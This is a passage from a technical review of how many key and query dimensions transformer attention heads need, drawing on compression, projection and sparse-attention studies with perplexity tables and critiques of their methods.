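The pattern mostly doesn't appear in larger models. Gupta and colleagues examined checkpoints from six training runs of GPT-2, Pythia and SmolLM2 models, and the gap between queries and keys grew over training only in Pythia-70M. In GPT-2 small, the gap rose sharply in the first few per cent of training and then shrank. Keys narrowed in all three Pythia models, but not in GPT-2 small or either SmolLM2 model. The smaller models may therefore show an early phase of training, as the researchers suggest.

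### Keeping only a few directions

Compression tests whether a few directions are enough by discarding the rest, whereas zeroing a few directions tests whether they are necessary. In *Thin Keys, Full Values*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compressed GPT-2 by replacing each layer's $W_K$, $W_Q$ or both with the closest matrix of lower rank. The table shows how much perplexity rose from the baseline of 24.91 without retraining.

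| Rank kept, of 768 | Keys compressed | Queries compressed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 256 | 10% | 62% | 85% |
| 192 | 26% | 181% | 265% |
| 128 | 130% | 498% | about 2,700-fold |

Compressing keys does much less damage than compressing queries here. But GPT-2 doesn't use RoPE, so the same procedure could keep different directions in an equivalent model with rescaled keys and queries. The difference between 26 and 181 per cent therefore depends on how training happened to scale the key and query matrices.

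The ranks also apply to a whole layer. At rank 192, the layer's 12 heads share 192 directions, and each head's keys can still vary in up to 64. Yao and colleagues divide 192 by 12 and describe this rank as 16 dimensions per head, but the result doesn't show that 16 directions are enough for a head.

Fine-tuning recovers most of the performance lost to compression. After brief fine-tuning of the queries and keys, the rank-192 model's perplexity was 1.8 per cent above that of an uncompressed model given the same training. In Mistral-7B, keeping a quarter of the key rank raised perplexity by 2.0 per cent after fine-tuning, but lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 29.9 to 25.8 per cent. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems closed most of that gap. These results show that a model can learn to work with fewer key directions, but the original model may have used more.

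Models trained with small keys from the start show more clearly how many dimensions each head needs. In a 125-million-parameter Llama-style model, cutting each head's queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16 raised perplexity by 4.3 per cent, and cutting them to 4 raised it by 11.0 per cent. At 7 billion parameters, heads with 32 dimensions instead of 128 reached about the same perplexity (9.2 against 9.3), though after only about three tokens of training per parameter. Yao and colleagues expect that longer training might reveal a modest loss in performance.

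### How many dimensions selection needs

Yao and colleagues argue that a head needs on the order of $\log N$ dimensions to tell $N$ kinds of token apart. They rely on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which $N$ points fit into that many dimensions with their distances roughly preserved. They tested this claim on two artificial tasks, using models with four heads per layer.

In one task, the model had to copy the token eight positions back, and it did so perfectly with one dimension per head. In the other, it saw eight key-value pairs, drawn from 16 possible tokens, and had to recall the value for a given key. Its accuracy was 65.2 per cent with one dimension per head and 100 per cent with two.

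With a single key dimension, a query can give its highest score only to the token with the largest or smallest key number. The token eight positions back can't always be one of those, so one head can't always find the right position this way. The model had eight heads in two layers, and several of them probably combined to produce the copying result.

Nor is $\log N$ a minimum. In principle, two dimensions are enough for any number of keys. Place $N$ keys evenly around a circle, and a query that points at one of them gives it the highest score. Its lead over its neighbours is

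$$L\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{N}\right)$$

where $L$ is its own score. A lead of 5 points requires a score of about 66 with 16 keys, and about 16,600 with 256. Extra dimensions let a head separate many keys without such enormous scores.

For language, Yao and colleagues infer that heads distinguish about $N = 256$ kinds of token, because eight dimensions per head were enough on a small dataset. They calculated $N$ from the number of dimensions, so it can't confirm the formula. On a dataset 50 times as large, using eight dimensions per head raised perplexity by 4.3 per cent.

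### Learned and random projections

Which directions are kept matters a great deal. Lanz, Cui and Parthasarathi (2026), in *DimPO*, used a linear map in each layer to reduce the dimension of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's 128-dimensional queries and keys, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They compared random maps, PCA, a map trained to reproduce the attention pattern, and their own method, DimPO, which mainly preserves the ranking of keys for each query. The table gives the KL divergence between the original and new attention patterns, averaged over layers.

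| Dimensions kept | Random | PCA | Trained on the pattern | DimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12.87 | 3.10 | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 16.06 | 7.07 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 16.83 | 6.49 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 16.84 | 6.45 | 2.39 | 2.31 |

One learned dimension matched the original attention better than the top 64 PCA directions did. The directions in which vectors vary most are evidently not always the ones that matter for attention, as in head A above. The single dimension might work this well mainly because it separates the attention sink from everything else.

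The comparison exaggerates the gap, though. Lanz and colleagues divide the new scores by the square root of the reduced dimension, so with one dimension the divisor is 1 instead of 11.3. A trained map can compensate by shrinking its outputs, but a random map or PCA can't. If the original pattern is the first argument of the KL divergence, ignoring the keys and spreading attention evenly over 4,096 tokens would give at most 8.3. The random maps do worse than that, so they probably produce large scores for the wrong tokens. Fitting one scale factor to each random map would be a much fairer control.

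Reproducing attention closely didn't guarantee better answers. When the last 20 of the model's 32 layers kept only 64 dimensions, the model's average score on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, fell from 95.0 to 52.4 with DimPO and to 38.9 with the map trained on the attention pattern. Keeping half of the dimensions, even well-chosen ones, was therefore not enough when done in most of the layers at once.

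*Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (O'Neill, Clancy and colleagues, 2026) also found that heads need a fairly large number of directions. In its models, all heads in a layer share one key projection, and each head adds its own low-rank correction. (Values work the same way.) These models predicted text slightly better than standard ones at four sizes up to 6.3 billion parameters. But to keep the heads about as different from one another as in a standard model, the correction needed a rank of 46 to 55 out of the head's 128 dimensions, or 36 to 43 per cent.

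### Finding tokens from a few key dimensions

Some methods use a few key dimensions only to choose which tokens to attend to. *SparQ Attention* (Ribar, Chelombiev and colleagues, 2023) takes the largest numbers in each query, reads only the matching key dimensions, and ranks the tokens by the resulting partial scores. It then computes attention over the top tokens with full keys. With this method, Llama 2 13B answered 80.7 per cent of SQuAD reading questions correctly while reading half the usual data, compared with 80.8 per cent normally. With an eighth of the data, it answered 74.9 per cent correctly. The dimensions are chosen separately for each query, so a head could still need all of them over a whole text.

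Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) make a stronger case for a small set of dimensions in *Post-Training Sparse Attention with Double Sparsity*, because they fixed the dimensions in advance. In Llama-2-7B, they ranked tokens by 8 of the 128 key dimensions and attended to the top sixteenth. They also tried random dimensions.

| How they chose the dimensions | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full attention, no selection | 5.47 |
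| Largest products of query and key | 5.76 |
| Largest in the queries | 6.45 |
| Largest in the keys | 6.61 |
| Random | 8.62 |

Choosing dimensions by key size closes 64 per cent of the gap between choosing them at random and using full attention, and choosing by products closes 91 per cent. This supports ranking by contribution scores over key size. Using a thirty-second of both the dimensions and the tokens raised perplexity to 12.01, but because both were reduced at once, it isn't clear which reduction caused the increase.

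Singhania and colleagues rank tokens by the principal directions of their keys. Using 32 of 128 directions in Llama-2-7B, they selected a quarter of the tokens, which overlapped about 90 per cent with the quarter that full keys would select. Perplexity rose from 5.11 to 5.18 when full keys selected the quarter and to 5.20 when the 32 directions did, so using fewer directions added only 0.02. In Llama-3-8B, perplexity was 5.66 with directions from keys before RoPE and 11.45 with directions from keys after RoPE. They suspect that the directions from keys after RoPE reflect the positions of tokens in the text they used for PCA. *SALS* (2025) also ranks tokens using compressed keys from before RoPE.

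*Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that no fast algorithm can always find a small set of heavily attended tokens, even when attention is highly concentrated. Using a few key dimensions to find these tokens therefore can't be reliable on every possible input, even though it worked on the texts and models that researchers tested.

A small set of dimensions can be enough to identify important tokens without being necessary. Even eight random dimensions held perplexity to 8.62 in Llama-2-7B, so the information that identifies these tokens must be spread fairly widely. Zeroing the best eight might therefore barely change the ranking, because the other 120 could supply much of the same information. Ranking tokens by those 120 alone would test this. Zero-K removed most of a sink's attention by zeroing one large number. A compression method that always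 keeps the largest dimensions would never reveal that dependence.
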